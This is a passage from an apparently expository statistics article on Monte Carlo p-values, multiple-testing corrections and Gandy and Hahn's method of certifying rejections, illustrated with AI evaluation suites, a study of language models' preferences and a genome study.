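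If the team estimates all ten p-values from separate draws, Holm's complete list of rejections matches the list from the exact p-values in about 31% of runs. The further drop is mostly because sampling error sometimes leads Holm to reject the third hypothesis, whose exact p-value is 0.008.

Benjamini-Hochberg does better on this suite, but its complete list of rejections is still right in only about 62% of runs. The sixth rejection has an exact p-value of 0.028 and a critical value of 0.030. The team keeps it if at most 29 null draws are as extreme as the observed statistic. The expected number is 28, so the team loses this rejection in about 37% of runs.

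With 99 draws, the smallest possible sampled p-value is 0.01, which is above Holm's first critical value of 0.005. The procedure therefore cannot reject any hypothesis, and its FWER is zero. But in every run it fails to reject the hypothesis with an exact p-value of 0.001, which Holm would reject if it used the exact values.

*QuickMMCTest* (Gandy and Hahn, 2014) counted such disagreements in a simulated suite of 5,000 tests at a level of 0.1. Benjamini-Hochberg reached the wrong decision on about 32 hypotheses on average with 1,000 draws per test, and on about 9 with 10,000 draws. Holm's procedure got 88 wrong with either number of draws. All 88 were missed rejections, because even 10,000 draws can't produce a p-value below Holm's first critical value of 0.00002.

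### Which guarantee a team needs

Error control is enough for a rule that a team applies repeatedly. A team that screens every new version of a model with Benjamini-Hochberg cares about its false alarms and missed regressions over a whole year. With another seed (the number that starts the random generator), the screen might have flagged a slightly different set this week, but this is just another source of chance, like the choice of items and the sampling of outputs. Agreement with the exact p-values could require far more draws to settle decisions that were close anyway.

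A release decision or an audit is different because people examine the single result. Two people who apply the same method to the same data should reach the same conclusion, a principle that the statistician Leon Gleser called the first law of applied statistics and that Gandy considers a reasonable requirement. Suppose a developer clears a model in some hazard category and an outside auditor, working from the same stored verdicts, does not. If their analyses differ only in the random seed, it will look as though one of them made a mistake even though neither did.

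In the ten-test suite, two teams that each use 999 draws will disagree about Holm's second rejection about 48% of the time. If each team instead keeps its resampling risk below ε, they disagree with probability at most 2ε, because they can disagree only when at least one of them departs from the decision the exact p-values give.

For a borderline p-value, a new sample of items could change the result far more than a new seed, and agreement with the exact p-value doesn't strengthen the underlying evidence. Seed noise is still worth reducing, because the p-value is meant to reflect uncertainty about the items, not noise the team adds through its null draws. With stored verdicts, the team can usually reduce that noise with little computation. The case for doing so is weaker when every null draw requires hundreds of fresh outputs and a grader.

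Publishing the seed lets others reproduce the number, but a different seed would have been just as legitimate. It also doesn't stop a team from trying several seeds and reporting the most favourable one. In Stoepker and Castro's example with p* = 0.06, a team that did this with ten seeds would get a rejection about 56% of the time, because error control assumes that the team runs the procedure only once. Stoepker and Castro recommend choosing between the guarantees before looking at the data. This seems right, since a team that has already seen a borderline result will be tempted to choose whichever guarantee suits it.

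### A study of language models' preferences

Few papers on language models specify which error-control guarantee is intended. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) regard coherent preferences as a condition for trusting AI agents, and in *Incoherent Values?* they tested whether models have them. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered from least to most desirable. A model then chose between each version and each of 30 fixed comparison statements, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should choose more desirable versions at least as often as less desirable ones.

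In one test, they checked whether a version's position on the ladder helps to predict the model's choices. For each ladder, they fitted a regression to 80% of the 210 pairs and measured its AUC on the rest. The AUC is the probability that the regression gives a higher score to a random trial in which the model chose the ladder statement than to one in which it did not. They made 200 null draws, each time shuffling the position labels across the 210 pairs and refitting the regression. They computed p-values with the added 1s, citing Phipson and Smyth, and applied Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.05 to the ladders of each model. Between 85% and 99% of ladders passed, depending on the model.

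The formula is right for this design, which aims at error control. The weak point is exchangeability, which Ajayi and colleagues assert because the split between training and test data stays fixed. But each version of a statement appears in 30 of the 210 pairs. If a model chooses some wordings more often than others for reasons unrelated to their order, its choices for or against a wording will tend to be the same across the 30 pairs that share it. Shuffling individual pairs breaks up these groups, while the real labels keep them together. The real labels can therefore predict choices better than the shuffled ones even if the intended order has no effect on the model's choices.

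Such accidental trends are common with only seven versions. If a model's preferences for the wordings were independent draws from a normal distribution, their correlation with position would exceed 0.5 in absolute value about a quarter of the time. The small p-values are therefore good evidence that the wording affects the choices, but weaker evidence that the order does. Because the ladders share the same comparison statements, FDR control would also require the dependence between them to take a suitable form.

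The design does not guarantee that the sampled p-values give the same results as the exact ones. Ajayi and colleagues fixed their seeds, so anyone with the code and data can reproduce their p-values, but they report no results from a second seed and no range for the exact p-values. When 95 of 100 ladders pass, the critical value is 0.0475, and a ladder passes if at most 8 of its 200 shuffles do at least as well as the real labels. A ladder with an exact p-value of 0.04 should pass, but it would pass with only about 59% of seeds.

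Probably few ladders are that close. The average AUC was 0.92 with the real labels and 0.66 with shuffled ones, a gap large enough that most ladders would pass with any seed. More shuffles of the same kind would settle the borderline cases but would not fix the exchangeability problem, which affects every ladder. To test whether the order matters, the team could keep all 30 pairs of each version together and shuffle the seven positions as blocks. There are only 5,040 such orders, so the team could compute every one instead of sampling.

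## Which corrections give stable decisions when p-values are known only within bounds

A finite number of null draws leaves uncertainty about every p-value. After 9,999 draws, a team might be confident only that one p-value lies between 0.004 and 0.007, and it will have a similar range for each of the other tests in the suite. The team doesn't need the exact p-values if a correction rejects the same hypotheses for every combination of values inside these ranges. There are infinitely many combinations, so the team can't check each one, and whether there is a shortcut depends on the correction.

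### Critical values and monotone corrections

Gandy and Hahn write the critical values as a function τ_α(i), where i is the rank of a p-value and α is the level. In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, for example, τ_α(i) = iα/m. When α is fixed, we can write τ(i).

A step-up correction rejects every hypothesis up to the largest rank at which the p-value meets its critical value, while a step-down correction stops rejecting at the first p-value that doesn't. With the same τ, the step-up correction therefore rejects at least as many hypotheses.

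A correction is monotone if lowering p-values or raising the level α never removes a rejection. Let h(p, α) be the set of hypotheses it rejects at level α, given the list p of all m p-values. Monotonicity means that h(p, α) ⊆ h(q, α′) whenever α ≤ α′ and every entry of q is at most the matching entry of p.

With a monotone correction, the team can find the stable decisions with two calculations instead of checking infinitely many combinations of p-values. The first applies the correction to the upper ends of all the ranges, and any hypothesis it rejects would also be rejected at any other values inside the ranges. The second uses the lower ends, and any hypothesis it fails to reject would not be rejected at any other values either.

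Some natural rules are not monotone. Suppose a team has time to investigate only three findings, so it rejects the three hypotheses with the smallest p-values. If the fourth-smallest p-value falls below the third, the hypothesis that ranked third is no longer rejected, even though its own p-value hasn't changed.

### Two conditions for stability

Gandy and Hahn add two conditions:

- The list of rejections stays the same when the p-values of rejected hypotheses fall and those of the other hypotheses rise.
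- The list is constant in a neighbourhood of the exact values. For some δ > 0, all p-values and levels within a distance δ of the exact ones give the same list.

Unless the decisions stay the same for all p-values close enough to the exact ones, even a tiny sampling error could change the list of rejections, so more draws might never settle it. The condition on falling and rising p-values saves computation. Once a team knows that the correction rejects a hypothesis, it can stop drawing for that test and leave its range wide, because the remaining uncertainty can't delay a decision about another test. If the ranges contain the exact p-values and keep narrowing for the undecided tests, a monotone correction that meets both conditions reaches the exact decisions after finitely many draws.

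Corrections differ in how far p-values can move before the list of rejections changes. In the suite of ten tests from earlier, Benjamini-Hochberg's smallest margin is at its sixth rejection, and its list stays the same as long as no p-value moves by more than 0.002. Holm's smallest margin is at its second rejection, and its list is guaranteed to stay the same only if no p-value moves by more than about 0.00026.

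### A simple criterion

For step-up and step-down corrections, Gandy and Hahn show that three requirements are enough:

- τ_α(i) never decreases as i increases.
- τ_α(i) is continuous in α and never decreases as α increases.
- No ordered exact p-value p*₍ᵢ₎ equals its own critical value τ(i).

This criterion removes the need to prove the conditions separately for each correction, as *MMCTest* (Gandy and Hahn, 2012) did for Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg. *Closure properties of classes of multiple testing procedures* (Hahn, 2016) adds that the requirements on τ are also necessary.

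If τ decreases with rank, lowering one p-value can remove the rejection of another hypothesis, so the correction isn't monotone. Suppose τ(1) = 0.05 and τ(2) = 0.01, and the two p-values are 0.03 and 0.5. The correction rejects the hypothesis with p = 0.03. If the other p-value falls to 0.02, the value 0.03 moves to rank 2, where it exceeds 0.01, and the correction no longer rejects its hypothesis.

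If τ never decreases, this can't happen. Suppose a step-up correction rejects k hypotheses. Their p-values are all at most τ(k), and this stays true if they fall. Every other p-value exceeds the critical value at its rank, and so exceeds τ(k), which means the rejected hypotheses keep the first k ranks. If the other p-values rise, the p-value at each later rank can't fall, so it still exceeds its critical value.

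By the same argument, the rejected p-values in a step-up correction can rise as far as τ(k) without changing which hypotheses are rejected. The smallest p-value in the ten-test suite could be 0.029 instead of 0.001, and Benjamini-Hochberg would still reject the same six hypotheses. Holm's procedure tolerates less error. If that p-value rose to 0.0052, it would exceed the first critical value of 0.005, and Holm would stop at once and reject nothing.

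The table gives τ for six common corrections and the number of hypotheses each rejects in the ten-test suite at α = 0.05.

| Correction | Direction | τ_α(i) | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | either | α/m | 1 |
| Šidák | step-down | 1 − (1 − α)^(1/(m+1−i)) | 2 |
| Holm | step-down | α/(m+1−i) | 2 |
| Hochberg | step-up | α/(m+1−i) | 2 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | step-up | iα/m | 6 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | step-up | iα/(m(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)) | 1 |

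Šidák's critical values are slightly larger than Holm's because they are calculated for independent tests. Hochberg's procedure uses Holm's critical values but starts from the largest p-value. It controls the FWER only if the tests are independent or have a suitable positive dependence. Benjamini-Yekutieli controls the FDR under any dependence by applying Benjamini-Hochberg with α divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m.

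All six meet the requirements on τ. Bonferroni's critical value is constant, and those of Benjamini-Hochberg and Benjamini-Yekutieli grow in proportion to i. For Holm and Hochberg, the denominator m+1−i shrinks as i increases, so the critical value rises. In Šidák's formula, the exponent on 1 − α rises with i, which makes the resulting power smaller and the critical value larger. Every formula in the table is also continuous and increasing in α. The only remaining question is whether an exact p-value equals its critical value.

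The criterion also covers Shaffer's refinement of Holm's procedure, which suits leaderboards. Comparing three models involves three null hypotheses of equal average performance, one for each pair. If one is false, at most one of the other two can be true, because two equalities would imply the third. Shaffer's critical values are therefore α/3, α and α, instead of Holm's α/3, α/2 and α.

### When the level depends on the p-values

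The requirements on α matter when the team estimates the level from the same p-values. Some versions of Benjamini-Hochberg raise the level if many null hypotheses appear to be false. Pounds and Cheng's method, for example, divides α by twice the average p-value when that product is less than 1. In the ten-test suite the average is 0.174, so the level rises from 0.05 to 0.143. The seventh critical value rises from 0.035 to 0.100, so the procedure now rejects the seventh hypothesis, whose p-value is 0.09.

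This rejection depends on tests that are far from significant. If the ninth p-value were 1 instead of 0.51, the level would be 0.112 and the seventh critical value 0.078, so the seventh hypothesis would no longer be rejected. Gandy and Hahn therefore use a range for the level as well. They combine the lowest p-values with the highest level, and the highest p-values with the lowest level. Narrowing the level's range may require more draws even for tests whose own result is clear.

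### Hommel's procedure

Hommel's procedure controls the FWER under the same conditions as Hochberg's and sometimes rejects more, but it is neither a step-up nor a step-down correction. It finds the largest k for which the k largest p-values, in increasing order, exceed α/k, 2α/k, …, α respectively. It then rejects every hypothesis with a p-value of at most α/k. If no such k exists, it rejects all the hypotheses.

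Gandy and Hahn give a counterexample with three tests. It works with the p-values 0.02, 0.03 and 1 at α = 0.05. The condition holds for k = 2, because the two largest p-values, 0.03 and 1, exceed 0.025 and 0.05 respectively. It fails for k = 3, because the second p-value, 0.03, does not exceed 0.0333. So k is 2, and the procedure rejects only the first hypothesis, whose p-value of 0.02 is below 0.025.

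Now let the second p-value rise to 0.04. The three p-values exceed 0.0167, 0.0333 and 0.05 respectively, so k becomes 3. The procedure then rejects only p-values of at most 0.0167. None of the three is that small, so it rejects nothing. The second hypothesis is not rejected before or after the change, but raising its p-value stops the first from being rejected. This violates the condition that decisions stay the same when rejected p-values fall and the others rise. Hommel's procedure meets the other requirements, because it is monotone and, for almost all sets of p-values, small enough changes don't alter its decisions.

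A team can still use Hommel's procedure with sampled p-values, but it can't stop sampling for a test as soon as that test's own result is clear. For example, if the team knows that the second p-value is between 0.028 and 0.045, it knows that the second hypothesis won't be rejected. But it can't decide about the first hypothesis until it knows whether the second p-value is above or below 0.0333. Hochberg's procedure avoids this complication, but in this example it rejects nothing in either case.

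A combination of two stable corrections can have the same problem. Suppose a team rejects only the hypotheses that both Benjamini-Hochberg and step-down Šidák reject. In an example by Hahn, the p-values are 0.034, 0.06 and 1, and α is 0.1. Benjamini-Hochberg rejects the first two hypotheses and Šidák only the first, so the combined rule rejects the first. If the second p-value rises to 1, Benjamini-Hochberg rejects nothing, because 0.034 is just above its first critical value of 0.0333, so the combined rule rejects nothing either. The team could instead use one step-down correction with the smaller of the two critical values at each rank. This meets the criterion and rejects only hypotheses that both corrections reject, but it can be stricter than the combined rule. In this example, it rejects nothing even with the original p-values.

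### Exact p-values that equal a critical value

If p-values vary continuously, the probability that one equals its critical value is zero. Gandy and Hahn point out that this isn't guaranteed for discrete p-values. These are common in AI evaluation, because pass/fail verdicts and small numbers of independent units allow only a limited set of values.

For example, a team might train three models with a new safety method and three without it, then permute the labels. There are 20 ways to choose which three models are labeled "new method", so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/20. If all three models with the new method score better than the other three, p* is exactly 0.05, and a single test at α = 0.05 rejects. With many random permutations, the sampled p-value would lead to rejection in only about half the runs. The team could instead keep drawing until it is confident which side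 of 0.05 the p-value is on. Gandy proved that his sequential method needs a finite number of draws on average for every p* except the threshold. *Detection of mean changes in partially observed functional data* (2025) notes that at the threshold, the method has probability at least 1 − ε of never stopping, where ε is the permitted resampling risk.

Small numbers of prompts have the same effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies how training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Nadaf groups all the responses to one prompt into a single cluster because they tend to be alike. A standard test set from Betley and colleagues contains only eight questions.

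With eight clusters, an evaluator can calculate the difference between two models' average scores in each cluster and use a sign-flip test. Each null draw gives every difference a random sign and recalculates the overall average. There are 2⁸ = 256 sign patterns. If all eight differences favour the same model, only the observed pattern gives such a high average, so the one-sided p* is 1/256, or about 0.0039, which is the smallest value possible with eight clusters.

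Nadaf's main comparisons used 75 or 83 clusters and 10,000 random draws, so the number of draws set the lower limit on those p-values. With eight clusters, the number of clusters sets the limit, and more draws can't lower it. Nadaf corrected one family of 17 comparisons with Holm's procedure, which makes the first critical value 0.05/17, or about 0.0029. The eight standard questions alone can't produce a p-value that small, so none of the 17 comparisons could have been significant on those questions.

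Now suppose a suite has m = 64 benchmarks with eight clusters each, and the team applies Benjamini-Hochberg at α = 0.05. The critical values are i/1,280, so the fifth is exactly 1/256. Suppose five benchmarks reach the minimum p-value of 1/256, and no larger p-value meets its own critical value. The exact procedure rejects all five hypotheses, but only because the fifth p-value equals its critical value, since the first four critical values are below 1/256.

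The team cannot certify this result with any number of random draws. More draws narrow the ranges around 1/256, but each range still extends to both sides of it, so the procedure rejects all five hypotheses at the lower ends and none at the upper ends. If the team instead uses the sampled p-values directly, with a separate set of 9,999 draws for each test, it rejects all five in only about 2% of runs, because all five estimates must be at or below 1/256. In nearly all the other runs, it rejects nothing. With more draws, the share of runs with all five rejections approaches 1 in 32.

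Such a tie is more plausible than it looks, because every sufficiently strong effect produces the same minimum p-value. If only four benchmarks reached that minimum, the procedure would reject none of them unless some larger p-values also met their critical values. With six, it would reject all six, and the result would be stable because 1/256 is clearly below the sixth critical value. The fifth p-value would still equal its critical value, so the requirement that no p-value equal its critical value is stricter than necessary.

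In many other suites, an exact p-value cannot tie with a critical value. The exact p-value of a sign-flip test, including the earlier coin-flip test, is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2. At α = 1/20, the critical values of Bonferroni, Holm and Hochberg all have the form 1/(20n) for a whole number n, and they can never equal such a p-value because their denominators contain a factor of 5. Benjamini-Hochberg's critical values, i/(20m), can equal one only if m is a multiple of 8.

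### Avoiding ties

The simplest remedy is to calculate exact p-values from every sign pattern. For 64 benchmarks with eight clusters each, this takes 16,384 calculations, about a quarter as many as 1,000 random draws per test. *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) suggests random draws only when there are more than ten clusters. The computer should compare p-values with critical values as fractions, since a rounding error could change the decision when the two are equal.

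Random draws in such small problems can produce p-values that are impossible under the exact test. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, compared versions of a model over three random seeds with a two-sided sign-flip test. Three seeds allow eight sign patterns, so the exact p-value can't be below 2/8, or 0.25, yet three of the reported values are 0.24. No data could have produced an exact p-value below the chosen level of 0.05, though Du presents the lack of significant results as deliberate caution. With five seeds the minimum is still 2/32, or 0.0625, although Du expects the protocol to have reasonable power with five or more. Cai and colleagues put the minimum for a 5% test at six clusters.

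If going through every pattern is impractical, a team can choose a slightly different α. At α = 0.0501, the fifth critical value in the suite of 64 is just above 1/256, so enough draws would confirm the five rejections. At α = 0.0499, enough draws would confirm that there are none. But in both cases the critical value is only 0.0000078 away from 1/256, and reducing the standard deviation of a sampled p-value to that size would take about 64 million draws per test. At α = 0.045 the gap is 50 times as wide, and about 25,500 draws per test give a standard deviation equal to it. A lower α also keeps the error rate within the original 5%, which a higher one may not. The team must choose α before seeing the data, because the choice decides all five results.

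More clusters are better still, if the team can collect them. With 83 clusters there are about 10²⁵ sign patterns, so an exact tie is very unlikely. The larger sample also lets the test detect smaller effects.

When neither remedy is available, for example because each null draw requires fresh outputs from a reference model, the team can allow a third answer for p-values near the threshold. In *Implementing Monte Carlo Tests with P-value Buckets*, Gandy, Hahn and Ding (2017) proved that if a method must always classify p* as above or below a threshold, it can't both keep the resampling risk below a small limit for every p* and need only a finite number of draws on average. For a threshold of 0.05, they recommend adding the interval from 0.045 to 0.055 as a possible answer that overlaps the other two. If the p-value is exactly 0.05, the test can then stop after a limited number of draws, but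 it shows only that the value is close to the threshold.

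## Certified rejections, certified non-rejections and undecided tests

Gandy and Hahn sort the tests in a suite into certified rejections, certified non-rejections and undecided tests. The probability that at least one certified decision differs from the one based on the exact p-values is at most ε, which the team chooses in advance. The team can stop drawing samples at any time. Stopping earlier leaves more tests undecided, but the bound still holds.

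### Intervals that hold at every number of draws

An ordinary confidence interval is valid for a number of draws fixed beforehand. If a team recalculates it after every batch, each recalculation adds a chance of error, and if the team continued forever, some interval would almost certainly miss p*. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) describes the same problem in online experiments, where continuous monitoring with fixed-sample methods substantially raises the false positive rate. A confidence sequence avoids this problem by providing a series of intervals, one for each number of draws, that with a stated probability all contain the true value.

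Gandy and Hahn use the sequence from Lai (1976), in *On Confidence Sequences*. If x of the first n null draws are at least as extreme as the observed statistic, the ends of the interval are the two solutions p of

(n + 1) · C(n, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n−x) = β,

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x draws from n, and β is the permitted probability that any interval in the sequence misses p*. Apart from the factor n + 1, the left side is the binomial probability of exactly x extreme draws. The interval therefore leaves out the values of p that make the observed count very improbable. If x is 0, the equation has only one solution, r, and the interval runs from 0 to r.

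The proof that this works is an argument about betting. Let p now be the exact p-value, and suppose a gambler spreads a stake of 1 evenly over all numbers u between 0 and 1. The money on u is a bet that extreme draws have probability u. An extreme draw multiplies it by u/p, and any other draw multiplies it by (1 − u)/(1 − p). These bets are fair, because the expected multiplier is p · u/p + (1 − p) · (1 − u)/(1 − p) = 1. After n draws, the gambler's total is the integral of u^x (1 − u)^(n−x) over u, divided by p^x (1 − p)^(n−x), which works out as

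1 / [(n + 1) · C(n, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n−x)].

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler who makes only fair bets and never goes into debt has a probability of at most β of ever turning 1 into 1/β. The gambler's total reaches 1/β exactly when p is outside Lai's interval, so the probability that the interval ever excludes p is at most β. Slides published by the Royal Statistical Society describe such an interval as the set of values for which the gambler didn't make much money.

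For example, suppose that 53 of 10,000 draws are extreme and β is 0.001. The interval runs from 0.0024 to 0.0099. It would be about two thirds as wide if it only had to be valid for a single look at exactly 10,000 draws. The real error probability is lower than β. In *A simple method for implementing Monte Carlo tests*, Ding, Gandy and Hahn (2016) calculated that it was about 0.0005 over the first 50,000 draws for an exact p-value of 0.05 and a permitted error of 0.001.

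### The algorithm

For a suite of m tests, the team sets β = ε/m and starts with the interval from 0 to 1 for every p-value. It then repeats four steps:

1. Make more null draws for some or all of the tests.
2. Calculate Lai's interval for each of these tests from all its draws so far, and keep only the part that overlaps with the test's previous interval.
3. Apply the correction to the m upper ends. Call the list of rejections A⁻.
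4. Apply the correction to the m lower ends. Call this list A⁺.

The hypotheses in A⁻ are the certified rejections, and those outside A⁺ are the certified non-rejections. Those in A⁺ but not in A⁻ are undecided. Because the intervals can only narrow, with a monotone correction A⁻ can only grow and A⁺ can only shrink, so a certified decision never changes.

If a new interval doesn't overlap the previous one, at least one of them does not contain p*. This should happen very rarely, so a team that sees it should check its code for a mistake before attributing it to chance.

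The free R package *Safe Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests*, by Gandy, Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues, implements a closely related algorithm and returns the confidence limits. Its defaults are ε = 0.01 and a testing level of 0.1, so a team that tests at 0.05 has to change the level. It includes functions for the Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections. Users can supply other corrections themselves, and would have to do so for Holm.

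### Why the exact list lies between the two

Suppose that every interval contains its p*. Each exact p-value then lies between its two ends, so for a monotone correction

A⁻ ⊆ h(p*) ⊆ A⁺,

where h(p*) is the list of rejections from the exact p-values. Every certified decision is then correct, in the sense that it matches the exact one.

For each test, the probability that any interval fails to contain p* is at most ε/m. Summing these bounds over the m tests, as in Bonferroni's correction, gives a probability of at most ε that this happens in at least one test. With probability at least 1 − ε, the exact list therefore lies between A⁻ and A⁺ after every round, including the one when the team decides to stop.

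As with Bonferroni, the tests can be related in any way. They can share items, outputs or a grader, and the team can use the same random relabellings for all of them. This is an advantage in AI evaluation, where tests in a suite often share data.

Within a single test, though, the null draws must be independent given the data, because Lai's interval relies on the binomial formula. A team could break this condition without noticing. Suppose it compares an API with a reference model, and each null draw should compare two fresh samples from the reference model. To save money, the team generates the first sample once and reuses it in every draw. As the team adds draws, the interval then narrows around a p-value specific to that sample instead of the correct one.

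### Whether every test gets a decision

Under the stability conditions from the previous section, A⁻ and A⁺ both reach the exact list after finitely many draws, with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof depends on the intervals of the undecided tests shrinking. Gandy and colleagues show that the width of Lai's interval is at most √(2 · ln((n+1)/β)/n), which tends to zero. (This bound is crude for small p-values. In the example with 53 extreme draws, it gives 0.057, while the actual width is 0.0075.) If some tests stayed undecided forever, their intervals would eventually be so narrow that every value inside them was close enough to p* to give the exact list. The certified tests might still have wide intervals, but under the first stability condition their remaining uncertainty can't affect the list. The correction would then give the same list at the upper and lower ends, so no test would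 be undecided, which contradicts the assumption.

This doesn't limit how long a team may have to wait. Hahn (2018) proved in *On the expected runtime of multiple testing algorithms with bounded error* that, for step-up and step-down corrections, no algorithm with this kind of guarantee can ensure even one decision in a finite expected number of draws. The expectation is also over the p-values, which can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In a step-up correction, all the decisions can depend on whether the largest p-value meets its critical value, and p-values extremely close to that critical value take so many draws that the average is infinite.

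In practice the situation is much better. Hahn simulated suites of up to 10,000 tests under Benjamini-Hochberg and found that when two p-values had not yet been placed between critical values, often only a handful of decisions were still open.

### False rejections among the certified ones

The earlier bound of α + ε also applies to the FWER of the certified Holm rejections, no matter when the team stops sampling. Undecided tests don't raise the FWER, because leaving one rejection off the list can't make another one false.

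Reporting only the certified rejections can raise the FDR, because leaving out correct rejections raises the share of false ones. If Benjamini-Hochberg rejects 20 hypotheses and one rejection is false, the false share is 5%. If the team has certified only ten of those rejections, including the false one, the share among the ten is 10%. Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, study the same problem for researchers who remove redundant findings from a list. In their toy example, the filter raises the false share from 1/6 to 1/3.

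The FDR is an average over datasets, so one bad list doesn't prove that a guarantee has failed, but the average can also exceed α. Suppose a team runs ten independent tests at α = 0.05, where five null hypotheses are true and the other five tests have exact p-values near zero. Benjamini-Hochberg has an FDR of 5 × 0.05/10, or 2.5%. Suppose also that the team draws first for the tests with true null hypotheses. If one of these has an exact p-value below 0.005, the team can certify its rejection before making any draws for the real effects. If the team stops there, its only rejection is false, while the exact list would have contained one false rejection out of six. If the p-value is between 0.005 and 0.010, the team has to certify one real effect as well, so the worst share of false rejections is 1/2, and so on. A team that always stopped at the worst moment would have an FDR of about 6%.

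Nobody could do this deliberately without knowing which null hypotheses are true, but it shows that no guarantee can cover every way of stopping. The problem disappears if the tests and their null draws are independent and the team fixes the number of draws for each test in advance. The upper end of an interval is then almost a valid p-value, because it is below p* with probability at most ε/m and is otherwise at least p*, which is conservative. Applying Benjamini-Hochberg to these upper ends gives the certified list, and its FDR is at most α + ε.

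For other cases, Gandy and Hahn give two bounds, each with its own stopping rule:

- The team chooses a factor η ≥ 1 and stops once it has certified at least one rejection and A⁺ is at most η times as large as A⁻. The FDR of A⁻ is then at most ηα. (If A⁺ becomes empty, the team stops with no rejections.)
- The team chooses a share ξ ≥ 0 and stops once undecided tests make up at most a share ξ of A⁺. The FDR of A⁺ is then at most α + ξ.

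Both bounds assume that the correction itself keeps the FDR at or below α. For the first bound, let R be the number of exact rejections and V the number of those that are false. A⁻ has at most V false rejections, so its false share is at most V/|A⁻|. This equals V/R times R/|A⁻|, and R/|A⁻| is at most η. For the second bound, in the worst case every undecided hypothesis is a true null, which adds at most ξ to the false share.

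Gandy and Hahn's proof assumes that the exact list always lies between A⁻ and A⁺. That can fail with probability ε, and the false share could then be as high as 1. The full bounds are therefore ηα + ε and α + ξ + ε.

A team must choose η or ξ before it starts. If its budget runs out before the stopping rule is met, it can still say that its certified decisions match the exact ones with probability at least 1 − ε, but it can't claim the FDR bound.

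### The suite of ten tests

The earlier suite has m = 10 and α = 0.05, and setting ε = 0.01 gives β = 0.001. The table gives the three sets, assuming that the share of extreme draws in each test equals its exact p-value. Each entry lists certified rejections, undecided tests and certified non-rejections, in that order.

| Draws per test | Benjamini-Hochberg | Holm |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 / 6 / 4 | 0 / 4 / 6 |
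| 10,000 | 4 / 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 / 7 |
| 100,000 | 5 / 1 / 4 | 1 / 1 / 8 |
| 200,000 | 6 / 0 / 4 | 1 / 1 / 8 |
| 3,000,000 | 6 / 0 / 4 | 2 / 0 / 8 |

The last Benjamini-Hochberg decision is the sixth rejection, with an exact p-value of 0.028 and a critical value of 0.030. The team can certify it once the upper end of the interval has fallen to 0.030. Substituting p = 0.030 and x = 0.028n into Lai's equation and solving for n gives about 198,000 draws. For Holm's second rejection, the exact p-value is 0.0053 and the critical value is 0.00556. This gap is about an eighth as wide, and the equation gives about 2.7 million draws. The number of draws needed in actual runs will vary, easily by a third in either direction.

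Whether this is feasible depends on the design. With stored verdicts on a few hundred items, a computer can make 2.7 million relabellings quickly. If every null draw takes 500 outputs from a reference model, as in the main experiments by Gao and colleagues, the same decision would require about 1.35 billion outputs. Most teams would sensibly leave the test undecided in that case.

To keep the total FWER at 5%, the team has to run Holm's procedure at level 0.05 − ε, so the choice of ε affects which hypotheses it can reject. With ε = 0.01, the second critical value falls to 0.0044, below the p-value of 0.0053, so even the exact procedure no longer rejects the second hypothesis. With ε = 0.001, the procedure still rejects it, but the gap between the p-value and the critical value is narrower than at level 0.05, and certifying the rejection would take nearly 10 million draws.

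The FDR bound for the longer list is not very useful in such a small suite. After 100,000 draws, A⁻ has five members and A⁺ has six. If the team had chosen η = 1.2 in advance, the FDR of the five certified rejections would be at most 1.2 × 0.05 + 0.01, or 7%. The corresponding bound for all six, with ξ = 1/6, is about 23%.

### A genome study, repeated 1,000 times

Gandy and Hahn tried the method on the genetics study mentioned earlier. Each test concerned one region of the genome and asked whether a particular chemical modification tended to occur near the region's beginning. A null draw moved the modifications around within the region but kept the distances between them. The correction was Benjamini-Hochberg at a level of 0.1, raised by Pounds and Cheng's method. (Gandy and Hahn give the number of tests as 3,466 in their introduction and 3,465 in the detailed analysis, which is the number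 used here.)

In 1,000 repetitions of the original sampling method, about 353 decisions were unstable, meaning that they switched in more than 1% of the runs. Gandy and Hahn then repeated the analysis with a fixed number of draws per test, once using the estimated p-values directly and once using Lai's intervals with ε = 0.01. The last three columns show averages over 1,000 runs.

| Draws per test | Unstable decisions, plain method | Certified rejections | Certified non-rejections | Undecided |
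|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 349 | 0 | 372.0 | 3,093.0 |
| 1,000 | 107 | 2,568.5 | 576.0 | 320.5 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 2,697.3 | 661.7 | 106.0 |

None of the decisions was unstable with the new method. Its drawback is greatest with 100 draws, where it certified no rejections. Because so many tests share an ε of 0.01, even a test with no extreme draws among 100 has a p-value interval that extends to 0.16.

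With 10,000 draws, about three tests were undecided for every decision that was unstable under the plain method. So most of the undecided tests would have received the same answer in nearly every run. The certifying method leaves them undecided because its guarantee has to cover all 3,465 decisions at once. The original total of 2,747 significant results also seems about right, since it lies between the 2,697 certified rejections and the maximum possible of 2,803. The sampling noise mostly affected which regions were on the list.

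Some of the remaining uncertainty came from the level rather than the individual tests. Pounds and Cheng's method depends on the average p-value, and the table uses an interval for that average calculated from all the draws together. With that interval, 106 tests were undecided after 10,000 draws. When Gandy and Hahn instead combined the ends of the separate intervals, about 191 were.

### What an undecided test means

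According to Gandy and Hahn, "undecided" can mean either that the exact p-values give a clear decision but the team hasn't made enough draws to find it, or that the decision is essentially arbitrary.

The first reading is correct unless a p-value equals a critical value and the tie affects the result. The second is a judgement about evidence, and it can be reasonable when the interval is narrow. After 100,000 draws, the interval for the second p-value in the ten-test suite runs from about 0.0042 to 0.0066, which includes Holm's critical value of 0.0056. The model's safety does not depend on which side of 0.0056 the exact value falls, and a slightly different α would have changed the answer.

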